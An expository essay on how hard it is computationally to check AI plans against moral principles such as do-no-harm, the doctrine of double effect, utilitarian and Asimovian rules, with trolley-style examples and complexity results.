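People can disagree about the default, and Beckers and colleagues consider this an advantage. For example, a dispute about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life becomes a dispute about what the patient could otherwise expect.

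Comparing utilities also corrects a flaw in the do-no-harm principle, which compares facts one at a time. Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that is about to hit a stationary vehicle and steers into a safety fence instead. This injures the driver, Bob, but a collision would have injured him much more severely. Suppose a planning task represents Bob's condition by one variable with the values "unhurt", "injured" and "severely injured". The fact "Bob is injured" holds at the end of the plan but not in the subplan without steering, where the variable's value is "severely injured". The do-no-harm principle therefore forbids steering, even though it spares Bob the worse injury. A modeller can avoid this by using separate yes/no variables for "injured" and "severely injured", but has to notice the problem first. Under the causal definition, steering harmed Bob only if some alternative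 would have left him better off. Bob claims that alerting him was such an alternative, because he would have found a safer way out.

### How hard is it to identify a cause?

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation in 2001, and later versions were revised to handle counterexamples. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) describes one of these. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and fires his own gun. A loads B's gun, but B does not shoot, and C loads and fires his own. The 2001 definition counts A's loading of the gun as a cause of the death, but Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition does not. Halpern simplified the definition in 2015, and Beckers and colleagues use that version.

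Each change affected how hard it is to decide whether a proposed event was a cause.

| Version | Deciding whether an event was a cause |
|---|---|
| 2001 | NP-complete if every variable has two values, otherwise Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| 2005 | D₂ᴾ-complete (Σ₂ᴾ-complete if the event involves only one variable) |
| 2015 | DP-complete |

Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz proved the results for the 2001 version, Aleksandrowicz and colleagues those for the 2005 version, and Halpern the one for the 2015 version. In a Σ₂ᴾ problem, a "yes" answer has a short witness, but checking the witness can be as hard as a co-NP-complete problem. That difficulty arises here because the two earlier versions let the checker give other variables values they never actually had. These versions therefore need a safeguard against misleading choices, which must hold for every subset of certain variables. The 2015 version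 holds variables only at their actual values, so it needs no such safeguard.

DP contains problems that combine an NP question with a co-NP question. For example, confirming that the largest group of mutual friends in a social network has exactly 300 members requires finding a group of 300 and ruling out a group of 301. When checking a cause, the NP part is to find an alternative and a set of variables to hold fixed, and the co-NP part is to rule out a smaller cause. D₂ᴾ is defined in the same way as DP, with Σ₂ᴾ in place of NP. All these classes lie inside PSPACE.

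In the appendix to *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an event harmed someone is DP-complete, which makes harm as hard to identify as causation. To show that it is at least as hard, they turn any question about causes into one about harm by adding an outcome that is bad exactly when the effect in question occurs.

Computing the amount of harm is complete for FP^NP[log n]. This is the class of calculations that a fast program could do if it could also query an imaginary device that instantly solves any NP problem, with the number of queries growing at most logarithmically with the input size. The program can list the possible amounts of harm in order, use the device to check whether the true amount is at least the middle one, discard the half that this rules out, and repeat. With a thousand possible amounts, this takes about ten queries.

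These results concern one particular event, such as a bombing. Checking a plan means deciding whether any set of its actions harms anyone. This is easier in one respect, because the checker can ignore the third condition, which rules out superfluous actions. If a set of actions fails only that condition, some smaller set within it meets them all. A harmful plan therefore has a short witness, consisting of the actions, the alternatives to them and the variables to hold fixed. Confirming that no part of the plan harms anyone is thus in co-NP, like the check for the do-no-harm principle.

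### A simpler definition and the dispute about it

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, avoid the search for causes by comparing an action with a single default action. The harm is the amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, or zero if the person would not have been. When the outcome of the default is uncertain, they take the average over what might have happened. In a planning task, where nothing is uncertain, the formula reduces to

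harm = max(0, U(default) − U(plan)),

where U is the utility of the person in question. If the default is to do nothing, a checker needs only one extra simulation. In the trolley model, the man's utility is −1 if the bystander pulls the lever and +1 otherwise, so pulling harms him by 2. The five go from −5 to +5, which is a benefit of 10.

Both groups of researchers apply their definitions to the same medical example. Half the patients with a disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but according to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1. Their definition explains this preference because, with no treatment as the default, Treatment 1 harms nobody, while Treatment 2 harms the 10% of patients whom it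 kills and who would have recovered without it.

Beckers and colleagues agree that Treatment 1 is less harmful but calculate different figures. They count everyone Treatment 2 kills as harmed, including those the disease would have killed anyway, which is 20% of patients. Assuming that the treatments' effects are independent, they calculate that Treatment 1 harms 20% × 80% = 16%, the patients who die under it but whom Treatment 2 would have cured. They object to using no treatment as the default because a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody, which would make refusing treatment preferable to Treatment 2.

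This objection is strong if the doctor's only aim is to minimize harm, but Richens and colleagues recommend maximizing expected utility minus the harm multiplied by a factor λ. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, giving no treatment scores 0.5 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so giving no treatment wins only if λ is greater than 3. They also allow other defaults, such as standard medical care. The drone is a more serious problem for their basic definition. If the default is doing nothing, the bombing counts as harmless because the refugees would have died anyway. For complicated cases, Richens and colleagues offer a more elaborate measure that accounts for the path by which an action leads to its outcome.

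### Which definition works for long plans?

Beckers and colleagues do not expect the complexity of their definition to be a major obstacle in practice. They argue that many models of interest have few variables, so a program can try every combination of values. In large models, such as those for public policy, they suspect that symmetries will reduce the work. Where the but-for test is good enough, the time a check takes depends mainly on the number of alternatives to the event in question.

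These arguments are convincing for a single decision, such as a choice between two treatments or whether a car should steer into a fence. They are much weaker for long plans, because the event may be any combination of the plan's actions. The but-for test doesn't solve this problem, since the proof about the barrier uses only that test. A computer that simulates a million subplans per second can try all the subplans of a 20-step plan in about a second, but it would need almost 13 days for 40 steps and more than 36,000 years for 60. Symmetry helps when actions are interchangeable. If a plan sends the same message to 1,000 people and only the number of messages matters, there are 1,001 cases to check instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. But most long plans consist of different actions that build on one another. A program may still find a harmful subset, or rule one out, without trying them all, but the theorem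 makes it unlikely that any method can do this quickly for every plan.

Comparing the plan with a single default is fast however long the plan is, but it can miss harms that are outweighed by benefits. Suppose a robot repairs a tenant's heating, a benefit of 5 to the tenant, but cracks a window, a harm of 3. The tenant is better off by 2 than if the robot had done nothing, so the comparison finds no harm. The do-no-harm principle still forbids the plan, because the robot could have skipped the action that cracked the window. Longer plans have more benefits to offset such damage. A better default would be the same plan without that action, but someone has to know about the window to choose it, and a program that looked for the right default by itself would have to search through the subplans again.

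## How hard is the doctrine of double effect to check?

The doctrine of double effect is more lenient than the do-no-harm principle because it permits some harms as side effects of doing good, including the man's death when the bystander pulls the lever. Checking whether a plan satisfies the doctrine is still co-NP-complete under Lindner and colleagues' definition, and the difficulty comes entirely from the rule that harm must not be a means to the goal.

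### The doctrine

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, describes the doctrine as the view that people may sometimes knowingly cause a harm that it would be wrong to intend. In this sense, people intend both their ends and their means, including means they regret.

In Philippa Foot's original version of the trolley problem, the driver of a runaway tram can steer away from five people onto a side track, where the tram will hit one. Foot contrasts the driver with a judge who can save five hostages from rioters only by having an innocent man executed. In both cases one person dies instead of five, but only the judge's plan requires the death. The driver's plan would still succeed if the man on the side track managed to cling to the side of the tunnel as the tram passed, whereas the judge would have to have the innocent man killed some other way if he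 survived his hanging.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas's defence of killing in self-defence. It quotes a traditional list of four conditions: the act must be good or indifferent in itself, the agent must not want the bad effect, the good effect must not come about through the bad one, and the good must be important enough to compensate for the bad. Philosophers dispute the doctrine. Foot once found the arguments for it conclusive, but came to think that her cases depend instead on the duty not to injure people being stronger than the duty to help them.

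### Five conditions on a plan

Lindner and colleagues turn the doctrine into five conditions. A plan with final state sₙ is permissible if and only if

1. every action in it has a value of at least zero;
2. at least one goal fact has a positive value;
3. no goal fact has a negative value;
4. no harmful fact that holds in sₙ is a means to a goal fact;
5. u(sₙ) > 0.

All but the condition on means are in P, since they take only lookups and one simulation.

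A fact is a means to a goal fact if the plan achieves the goal fact but would not achieve it if the first fact were removed from the effects of some of the plan's actions. To test this, the checker deletes only that effect and keeps the actions' other effects. When it checks the do-no-harm principle, it skips whole actions instead.

Lindner and colleagues use two examples to explain why the definition says "some of the actions". In one, a robot has to make an object visible, so it switches on a lamp and lights a candle. Each action has the effect "room illuminated". If the checker deletes this effect from only one action, the other still lights the room and the object stays visible. The checker has to delete the effect from both actions to find that illuminating the room was a means to the goal.

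Deleting every occurrence doesn't always work either. Suppose pressing a switch makes the fact "pressed" true, and an exogenous event then toggles the light and resets the switch. The light starts off, the goal is for it to be off at the end, and the plan presses the switch twice. Deleting both "pressed" effects leaves the light off, so the goal is still met, but deleting only one leaves the light on. The checker therefore has to consider every subset of the actions that have the effect.

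### Why the condition on means is hard to check

Checking this condition is in co-NP for the same reason as checking the do-no-harm principle. The short witness consists of a harmful fact, a goal fact and a list of actions from which to delete the harmful effect. To show hardness, Lindner and colleagues sketch a variant of their 3-SAT reduction that deletes effects instead of skipping actions. They give the goal a value of 2 and the harm a value of −1, so the plan meets all the other conditions and its permissibility depends only on whether the harm is a means.

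However, this check is often much faster than the check for the do-no-harm principle. The number of subsets depends on how many actions have the same harmful effect, not on the length of the plan. If three actions in a 100-action plan can injure a certain person, the checker needs at most eight simulations for that injury, whereas the plan has 2¹⁰⁰ subplans. The check is hard when many actions in a plan cause the same harm.

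The test is fast in such cases because it considers one harmful fact at a time, but for the same reason it can miss harm used as a means. Suppose a robot breaks two windows to set off an alarm, and either break would have been enough. "Window 1 broken" and "window 2 broken" are different facts, so the test deletes them separately. When it deletes one, the other still sets off the alarm. The test therefore counts neither break as a means, although the robot had no other reason for breaking the windows. This example is similar to the lamp and the candle, except that the two actions no longer share an effect.

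### The lever and the footbridge

| Condition | Pull the lever | Push the man |
|---|---|---|
| No bad action | met (0) | violated (−1) |
| Something good in the goal | met (+5) | met (+5) |
| Nothing bad in the goal | met | met |
| No harm as a means | met | violated |
| Total above zero | met (4) | met (4) |
| Result | permissible | impermissible |

In the trolley model, the man's death is an effect of the event *advance*, so *pull* has no such effect to delete. Even if the checker deleted his death from *advance*, the five would survive, because the tram is on the side track. In the footbridge model, "man dead on the track" is the only effect of *push*. If the checker deletes it, the man stays on the bridge and the tram kills the five, so his death is a means to saving them.

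In a variant by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, it matters whether the checker may delete effects from events. The side track loops back to the main track ahead of the five, and the tram stops only because it hits the man. In a model where his death stops the tram, the death is again an effect of an event. Lindner and colleagues' definition mentions only the actions in the plan, so, read literally, it makes the death a side effect. A preliminary definition in their workshop version also covers the effects of events, which makes the death a means.

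### Where does the harm begin?

The footbridge result also depends on how the model represents the man. One variable records both where he is and whether he is alive. If we use two variables instead, pushing him has the separate effects "man on the track" and "man dead". When the checker deletes only "man dead", he still lands on the track and stops the tram, so his death no longer counts as a means. Pushing him then violates only the condition on bad actions, and that violation depends on the −1 that the modeller assigned to *push*.

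Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Foot illustrates it with cave explorers trapped by rising water behind a fat man stuck in the entrance. They have a stick of dynamite. She writes that it would be ridiculous for them to argue that they intend only to blow him into small pieces and merely foresee his death. But she acknowledges that it is hard to say how close a harm must be to the means before it counts as part of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear solution has emerged.

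Sometimes it is right to separate the harm from the means. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that applied the doctrine during a fire at night. The residents needed the lights on to see their way out. The model gave "lights on" a value of −1, for the electricity, and the residents' safety a value of 10. Because this made the lights a harmful means to getting people out, the program rejected turning them on, and the home did not evacuate. The researchers who built the system could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on, which would make it a side effect and allow the home to evacuate.

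This is the same change that excuses pushing the man. It seems sensible for the electricity and absurd for the death, but the formal conditions don't distinguish the two, so the modeller has to decide, and may be biased. Research by Joshua Knobe, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia, found that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it.

Another solution for the smart home is to apply the condition on means only to serious harms. The traditional doctrine concerns grave harms such as deaths, and a surgeon may amputate a limb as a means of saving a life. A modeller could set a limit such as −100 and ignore any milder harm. The check would remain co-NP-complete, because one can make the harm in the hardness proof as serious as needed and raise the value of the goal to match.

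### A plan that does no harm but uses harm as a means

A plan can pass the do-no-harm principle and still violate the condition on means. Lindner and colleagues give an abstract counterexample, which we illustrate with a barge. Its left compartment is empty and its right compartment is full of cargo. A robot floods both with a single action. At the next time step, the barge gets through a narrow gate if it is level, meaning that both compartments are flooded or both are dry. At the same moment, a wave floods the right compartment whatever the robot has done. The goal is to get through the gate, and the only harmful fact is "right compartment flooded".

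If the robot had done nothing, the wave would have ruined the cargo anyway, so the plan passes the do-no-harm principle. But if the robot's action had flooded only the left compartment, the barge would have tilted and missed the gate, so flooding the cargo is a means to the goal.

This result fits the ordinary meaning of "means", because once the left compartment was flooded, flooding the right one kept the barge level. One could still call it a flaw in the test for a means. The barge would have got through if the robot had done nothing, and the robot has no action that floods only the left compartment, so the test relies on a situation that the robot could not have brought about. But the do-no-harm principle is more doubtful here, because it permits any harm that would have happened anyway, as it did when the drone bombed the refugees. A checker for double effect can't skip the test for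 a means just because a plan has passed the do-no-harm principle.

### Reasoning about beliefs and intentions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, use a much more expressive language, a first-order modal logic. "First-order" means that it can make statements about all objects of a kind, such as every person on a track. "Modal" means that it also has operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do. An action is permissible if

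- one cannot prove that it is forbidden;
- its net utility is above a chosen positive threshold;
- one can prove that the agent intends some good effect, and cannot prove that it intends a bad one;
- one can prove that no bad effect is a means to a good one.

To test whether one effect is a means to another, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program removes every statement that mentions the objects involved in the first effect. For example, if a stone breaks a window, the window no longer breaks once the program removes all statements about the stone. They acknowledge that this can be crude. If the first effect is a bat hitting a window, the program removes the window as well as the bat.

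A program that checks actions against the doctrine of double effect was tested on two trolley scenarios, each with two people on the main track. In one, the agent can switch the trolley onto a track with one person. In the other, it can push that person in front of the trolley. The program approved switching and rejected pushing, because pushing uses the person's death as a means to save the other two. Each scenario had fewer than 40 formulas, and each step of the analysis took about a second or less.

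These times do not put a limit on how long larger problems could take. First-order logic is only semi-decidable, which means that a program searching through all possible proofs will eventually find one if it exists, but may search forever if none does. Two of the requirements are that no proof exists, so the program may never finish checking a permissible action. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord recognize that the logic is undecidable and hope to reduce the problem by reusing common patterns of proof. Lindner and colleagues' check always ends, though it may take exponential time.

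Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also propose a simpler test for plans, in which one effect is a means to another if it is a precondition of some action and a later action produces the other effect. This test is fast, but Lindner and colleagues show that it gives wrong answers. Suppose a robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob first and Alice second. Under the test, Bob's wish for tea is a means to Alice's having tea, because his wish is a precondition of serving him and Alice is served later. Taken literally, the test also fails to count Bob's wish as a means to his own tea, because the action that requires the wish is the same one that gives him the tea.

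### What does the agent intend?

The main weakness of Lindner and colleagues' conditions is that they treat the goal of the planning task as the agent's intention. Foot compares merchants who sell cooking oil they know to be poisonous with gravediggers who sell the same oil to create work for themselves. If the gravediggers' stated goal is "graves ordered", the checker finds that the deaths are a means to it. If the stated goal is only "oil sold", the deaths look like a side effect. (Both plans would still fail on the total if the deaths had a large enough negative value.)

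Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but the second car has learned to like killing dogs. They conclude that a checker needs access to an agent's intentions, not just its actions. A conventional planner has an explicit goal, which they accept as its intention. They consider verification impossible for a system whose workings are hidden, because asking the system what it intends would mean relying on it to answer honestly. Even in their own tests, the program derived the intention to save the two people from premises that the agent ought to save them and believed that it ought to, rather than discovering the intention itself.

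A formal definition of intention could replace the stated goal. In Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, written with the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner, the basic idea is that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted as it did had the action made no difference to that outcome. More exactly, an agent that does *a* intends to affect a set of outcomes O if O is part of a set O′ such that

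- if the outcomes in O′ were fixed as they are under *a*, some alternative action would be at least as good for the agent as *a*;
- no smaller part of O′ has this property.

If the results of actions are uncertain, "good" refers to expected utility. For example, suppose the human's death has a value of −10 for both cars, while the dog's death has a value of −1 for the first car and +1 for the second.

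| Choice | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the dog | −1 | +1 |
| Hit the human | −10 | −10 |
| Hit the human, but the human is unharmed | 0 | 0 |
| Hit the human, but the dog dies anyway | −11 | −9 |
| Hit the human, but the human is unharmed and the dog dies anyway | −1 | +1 |

For the first car, fixing the human's safety is enough to make the alternative better than hitting the dog, so it intends to spare the human, and the dog's death is a side effect. For the second car, the alternative becomes better only if both the human's safety and the dog's death are fixed, so it intends both to spare the human and to kill the dog.

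The definition also handles the two-window case correctly. If window 1 were going to break anyway, the alarm would sound and the robot would have no reason to act, so the robot intends window 1 to break. The same reasoning applies to window 2. But the definition doesn't solve the problem of closeness. In the loop case, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find that the agent intends the man's death if one variable represents both the collision and the death, but intends only to hit him if they are separate variables.

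The result can also depend on which alternatives the checker considers. In one of their examples, an agent can save George, save Tom and Jim but ruin an expensive pair of shoes, or do nothing. The agent saves George. A checker that compares this choice with doing nothing finds only an intention to save him, but one that compares it with saving Tom and Jim also finds an intention to protect the shoes.

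Deciding whether an agent intended to perform an action takes polynomial time, because it only requires comparing expected utilities. Deciding whether it intended an outcome seems much harder. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that this is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, since the checker has to find a suitable set of outcomes and also rule out every smaller one. But they expect few outcomes to matter to an agent in practice. If the set can contain at most *k* outcomes, the check takes polynomial time, with *k* as the exponent. With 100 possible outcomes and a limit of three, the checker has 166,750 non-empty sets to consider.

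The checker also needs the agent's own beliefs and utilities, which may differ from the moral values in the planning task. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to infer intentions from behaviour instead. It revises Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, partly because that definition implies that agents can intend outcomes they don't believe they can influence. The behavioural version of the revised definition is based on how an agent's choices change when its environment changes. It agrees with the version based on beliefs and utilities if the agent chooses optimally in each changed environment and changes its behaviour only to gain utility. Under those assumptions, testers could put the two cars on a road where they can avoid both the human and the dog. The first car would avoid both, and the second would still hit the dog.

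## Why is it so hard to check that no better plan exists?

A checker tests a plan for harm, or for harm used as a means, by comparing it with altered versions of the same plan. A utilitarian check also has to cover plans that have nothing in common with the original, because utilitarianism holds that people should do whatever leads to the best outcome overall. A plan therefore fails if any other plan available to the agent would have led to a better outcome. Lindner and colleagues proved that this check is PSPACE-complete, even for a plan with only one action.

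### The utilitarian test

Under their utilitarian principle, a plan with final state sₙ is permissible if and only if

u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for every reachable state s′.

Lindner and colleagues count a state as "reachable" only if things can end up that way after the last exogenous event. In the trolley model, this excludes the initial state, because the tram will move whatever the bystander does. Everyone is alive in the initial state, so its total is 6. Pulling the lever leads to a total of 4 and doing nothing to −4, so pulling is permissible and doing nothing isn't. If the initial state counted as reachable, neither would be permissible. In the footbridge case, pushing the man is likewise permissible and doing nothing isn't, because the test doesn't count the −1 attached to the act of pushing.

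The better state doesn't have to satisfy the agent's goal. For example, a robot's goal might be a mown lawn, worth 1, in a garden where mowing would kill a family of hedgehogs, an outcome worth −10. Every plan that achieves the goal ends at −9, while leaving the lawn alone ends at 0, so all of those plans are impermissible. There is always a best reachable state, since there are only finitely many, but the agent may have to fail at its task to reach it.

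### How a checker can manage with little memory

The check is in PSPACE because a program can search all the alternatives while storing very little. It simulates the plan, computes the total, and then goes through every conceivable state one at a time. Whenever a state has a higher total, the program checks whether the agent could reach it, and if so, the plan is impermissible. If the program finds no such state, the plan is permissible. There may be an enormous number of states, but the program only has to store its current place in the list.

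Deciding whether the agent could reach a particular state is harder, because the route may be too long to write down. The standard solution, which Walter Savitch published in 1970, is to search for halfway points. To find out whether a route of at most 1,024 steps leads from state s to state t, the program tries every state m as the halfway point. For each m, it checks whether it can get from s to m in at most 512 steps, and then from m to t in at most 512. It splits each check in the same way until it gets down to single steps, which it can test directly. After checking the first half of a route, it can reuse the same memory for the second half.

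With n yes/no variables, the shortest route between two states has fewer than 2ⁿ steps, because it never visits the same state twice. The program therefore needs at most n levels of splitting, and at each level it stores a start, an end and a halfway point. For 300 variables, that is 300 × 3 × 300 = 270,000 bits, or about 34 kilobytes. If there are exogenous events, the program also needs a clock to track when they are due. But the program can be very slow. Even for twenty variables, it may have to test single steps up to 2⁴²⁰ times, which is more than 10¹²⁶. Faster methods exist for a model that small, but they use more memory.

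### Turning any planning task into a moral question

The other half of the proof shows that a fast utilitarian checker could also solve any planning problem. Lindner and colleagues start with an arbitrary planning task Π with goal s⋆ and add a few things to it:

- two variables, g₁ and g₂, both false at the start;
- an action a₁, which has no precondition and makes g₁ true;
- an action a₂, which has the precondition s⋆ and makes g₂ true.

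The new goal is g₁. The facts "g₁ is true" and "g₂ is true" are worth 1 each, and everything else is worth 0. The plan to check consists of a₁ alone.

For example, suppose a₁ is bringing a patient a blanket and a₂ is bringing the patient medicine from a locked cabinet. The original task Π is to open the cabinet, which may involve any number of keys, doors and codes. A robot that brings only the blanket reaches a total of 1. The only higher total is 2, which requires bringing the medicine too.

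If Π has a solution, the robot can open the cabinet and bring both the medicine and the blanket, so bringing only the blanket is impermissible. If Π has no solution, the robot can never take a₂, so 1 is the best possible total and bringing only the blanket is permissible. The plan a₁ is therefore permissible exactly when Π has no solution. Deciding whether a planning task has a solution is PSPACE-complete. Deciding whether it has none is equally hard, because an algorithm can swap its "yes" and "no" answers, so the utilitarian check is also PSPACE-complete.

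(The published proof calls a₁ the only possible plan, which isn't quite right. The robot could also fiddle with the cabinet before bringing the blanket. The argument doesn't depend on this, because it concerns only whether a₁ by itself is permissible.)

The do-no-harm principle is easy to check for a plan with one action. Such a plan has only two subplans, the plan itself and doing nothing, so two simulations are enough. A short plan doesn't make the utilitarian check easier, because the number of alternatives depends on the situation, not on the plan.

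### When the better plan is too long to write down

Showing that a plan fails the utilitarian test requires a better plan as a witness, and that plan may be exponentially long. By contrast, a harmful plan always has a short witness, consisting of a harmful fact and a list of actions to skip.

The earlier example of switches that work like a binary counter makes this concrete. With three switches, and 1 for "on", the states follow one another in this order:

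000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111.

In each state but the last, the agent can turn on only one switch, the rightmost one that is off, so it can't take a shortcut. Turning on all three switches takes 2³ − 1 = 7 steps, and turning on twenty takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575. If the cabinet opens only when all twenty switches are on, the shortest plan that is better than bringing the blanket has 1,048,577 actions. Yet the twenty switch actions have only 420 preconditions and effects in total. Each further switch doubles the length of the plan. With fifty switches, a computer that simulated a million actions per second would need almost 36 years to confirm that the better plan works, even if it were given the whole plan.

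This particular question is easy, though, despite the length of the plan. The agent can turn on all the switches, however many there are, by turning on all but the leftmost, then the leftmost, which turns the others off, and then repeating the first part. This argument takes a few lines, so nobody has to check a million steps. The theorem implies that arguments this short can't exist for every planning task unless NP and PSPACE are equal, which few theorists believe.

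Showing that a plan is permissible means showing that no other plan leads to a better state, which is also sometimes easy. In the earlier example of the cracked footbridge, the robot's plan ends with the bridge repaired and open, for a total of 12. No conceivable state has a higher total, so the checker doesn't have to look at any alternatives. In the trolley model, pulling the lever reaches a total of only 4, while the highest conceivable total is 6, so the checker has to find out whether the bystander could have saved all six people.

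The test counts a plan as a better alternative even if it takes a million actions to gain one extra unit of utility, because the total depends only on the final state, not on how many actions the plan takes. One could object that such a plan is hardly a serious alternative, but the result depends on allowing plans this long. If alternatives were limited to some polynomial length, the check would be in co-NP.

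### A duty to prevent harm

The difficulty doesn't depend on adding up utilities. Asimov's fictional law forbids robots not only to injure people but also to let them come to harm through inaction. Lindner and colleagues call their version of this the Asimovian principle. A plan with final state sₙ is permissible if and only if,

for every harmful fact that holds in sₙ, no alternative plan ends in a state without that fact.

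The do-no-harm principle has nearly the same form, but it covers only subplans. Since every subplan is also an alternative, any plan that satisfies the Asimovian principle also satisfies the do-no-harm principle. The reverse is false, because doing nothing always satisfies the do-no-harm principle but violates the Asimovian principle whenever the agent could have prevented some harm.

The Asimovian principle applies to each harm separately, so it may forbid every option. In the trolley model, pulling the lever is impermissible because the man could have lived, and doing nothing is impermissible because the five could have lived. The same problem arises for a robot that has time to close only one of two leaking taps, one in the kitchen and one in the bathroom. Whichever tap it closes, it could have prevented the flood in the other room. A utilitarian checker would compare the damage in the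 two rooms and approve the better choice.

Checking the Asimovian principle is PSPACE-complete. Polynomial memory is enough because at most one harmful fact per variable can hold in the final state, and for each of these the checker runs a planner to find out whether the agent could have reached a state without it. To prove hardness, Lindner and colleagues take a planning task with a single goal fact, assign the value −1 to that fact being false, and check the empty plan. For example, if the goal is to free a trapped cat, "cat trapped" becomes the only harmful fact. Doing nothing is then permissible exactly when no sequence of actions would free the cat.

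One statement in the published proof is backwards, namely that the empty plan is permissible if and only if a solution exists. That holds only when the goal is already true at the start. When the goal is false at the start, the existence of a solution makes the empty plan impermissible, as the proof's last sentence correctly states. The theorem still holds because tasks whose goals are already true are trivial and can be set aside.

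The result complicates the view that doing nothing is the safe default. A checker can approve inaction under the do-no-harm principle without any computation, but if the agent also has a duty to prevent harm, approving inaction can be as hard as solving an arbitrary planning problem.

### Conflicting values and undominated plans

Grandi and colleagues found the same difficulty for values written as temporal formulas. They call a situation a moral conflict if no plan of any length satisfies all of the agent's values. The hospital robot whose way is blocked faces a moral conflict if its goals count among its values, because it must either annoy the person or arrive late. Some conflicts, like this one, depend on the initial state. Others arise from the available actions whatever the initial state, or from the values themselves, as when one value is "always the door is open" and another is "eventually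 the door is shut".

Recognizing a moral conflict is PSPACE-complete. To turn a planning task into a question about conflict, one gives the agent a single value, "eventually the goal is true". The agent faces a conflict exactly when the task has no solution. (The printed proof leaves out "eventually", and without it the value would concern only the initial state.)

An agent in a moral conflict has to give up some of its values. It makes sense to keep a set of values that the agent can satisfy together, but could no longer satisfy if it added back any value it dropped. The hospital robot has two such sets. It can drop "never annoying" and sound the horn, or drop "without delay" and ask. To test whether a proposed set qualifies, a checker can check the set for conflict, then check it again with each dropped value added back one at a time. If the agent has dropped three values, this takes four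 checks, but each may be as hard as planning. Grandi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set qualifies is PSPACE-complete too.

Their last hardness result is the closest to the utilitarian test. A plan is undominated if no plan of at most k steps is better under the agent's ranked values. Comparing two given plans is in P, but deciding whether a plan is undominated, with no second plan supplied for comparison, is PSPACE-complete.

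This result depends on how the limit k is written. As an ordinary number, 1,048,577 takes seven digits, so a short input can allow very long plans. If the input instead had to contain one mark for each permitted step, any better plan would be about as short as the input, so it would serve as a short witness and the check would drop to co-NP. Grandi and colleagues argue that the check needs little memory by giving a procedure that stores the whole rival plan. That argument works only if the limit is written in marks, but their hardness result needs it written as a number. The theorem still holds, because a program can use the search for halfway points here too, keeping track of which formulas the agent has yet to satisfy.

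All of these problems are hard because they include the question of whether the agent could bring about a certain state of affairs, which is PSPACE-complete even without moral considerations. None of them requires arithmetic with utilities, and some require only one value.

### Is deontology cheaper?

Lindner and colleagues' results suggest that deontology takes much less computation to check than utilitarianism, since their deontological principle takes one lookup per action. An earlier paper, *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (Reynolds, 2005), reached a different conclusion. It defined a condition that an action must satisfy for each of three theories and analysed how long each condition takes to meet. Hedonism was the least complex, while deontology and consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, fell into equivalent complexity classes.

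The two results are compatible because they concern different problems. Lindner and colleagues' deontological checker receives a table in which a person has already written the moral value of every action. Their utilitarian checker receives values for individual facts and has to work out which combinations of facts the agent can bring about. In Reynolds's problem, the task is to evaluate the action, so neither theory is given the action's moral value in advance.

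The comparison changes if both theories receive the same kind of input.

| What the checker receives | A deontological question | A utilitarian question |
|---|---|---|
| A complete list of options and their values | Does the plan contain a forbidden action? One lookup per action | Does any option have a higher value? One pass through the list |
| A planning task | After this plan, can the agent still keep its promise? PSPACE-complete | Could the agent have reached a better state? PSPACE-complete |

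With a complete list of plans and their utilities, the utilitarian check is as easy as finding the largest number. But the list can be very long, especially when the order of the actions matters. If the agent may take each action at most once, ten actions give 1,024 combinations but 9,864,101 sequences.

The promise in the table shows that checking whether a plan meets a duty can be as hard as checking whether its outcome is the best possible. Suppose a robot has promised to return a key by the evening, and its plan for the morning must not make this impossible. Checking the plan means deciding whether any sequence of actions leads from the plan's final state to the key's return, which is again the ordinary planning problem. If the plan already included returning the key, one simulation would be enough to check it.

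*Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) argues that deontology scales better because a consequentialist program needs more time and memory as actions become more complex and affect more people, while Kant's ethics evaluates only the structure of the action. A rule against lying does stay the same length when a lie reaches a million people instead of one. But Kant's test is whether everyone could act on the same principle. His example is a person who borrows money on a false promise to repay it. The test rules this out because nobody would believe such promises if everyone made them, which is a prediction about how people would react. A program must either derive the prediction or receive it as a premise. If it receives the premise, the check may well take little computation, but then a person has done the hard part, as with the −1 for pushing.

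A moral constraint becomes PSPACE-complete to check by referring to everything the agent could do, whether or not the constraint is consequentialist. Some consequentialist rules are easy to check, such as the requirement that a plan's total be above zero. Considering other people doesn't in itself require much computation either. Given a table of what everyone minds, a program can test 100 actions against 20 preferences of each of 1,000 people with two million lookups.

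### Does the difficulty count against utilitarianism?

One could argue that utilitarianism must be mistaken because a moral theory should tell people what to do, and nobody can have a duty to find the best plan if finding it could take longer than the age of the universe.

The theorem gives this argument less support than it seems to. It is about the hardest cases, and many real choices have only a few serious options. The argument would also count against duties that most people who reject utilitarianism still accept, such as preventing a serious harm when one easily can and not making one's promises impossible to keep. Checking a plan against either duty is PSPACE-complete when the duty refers to everything an agent could do.

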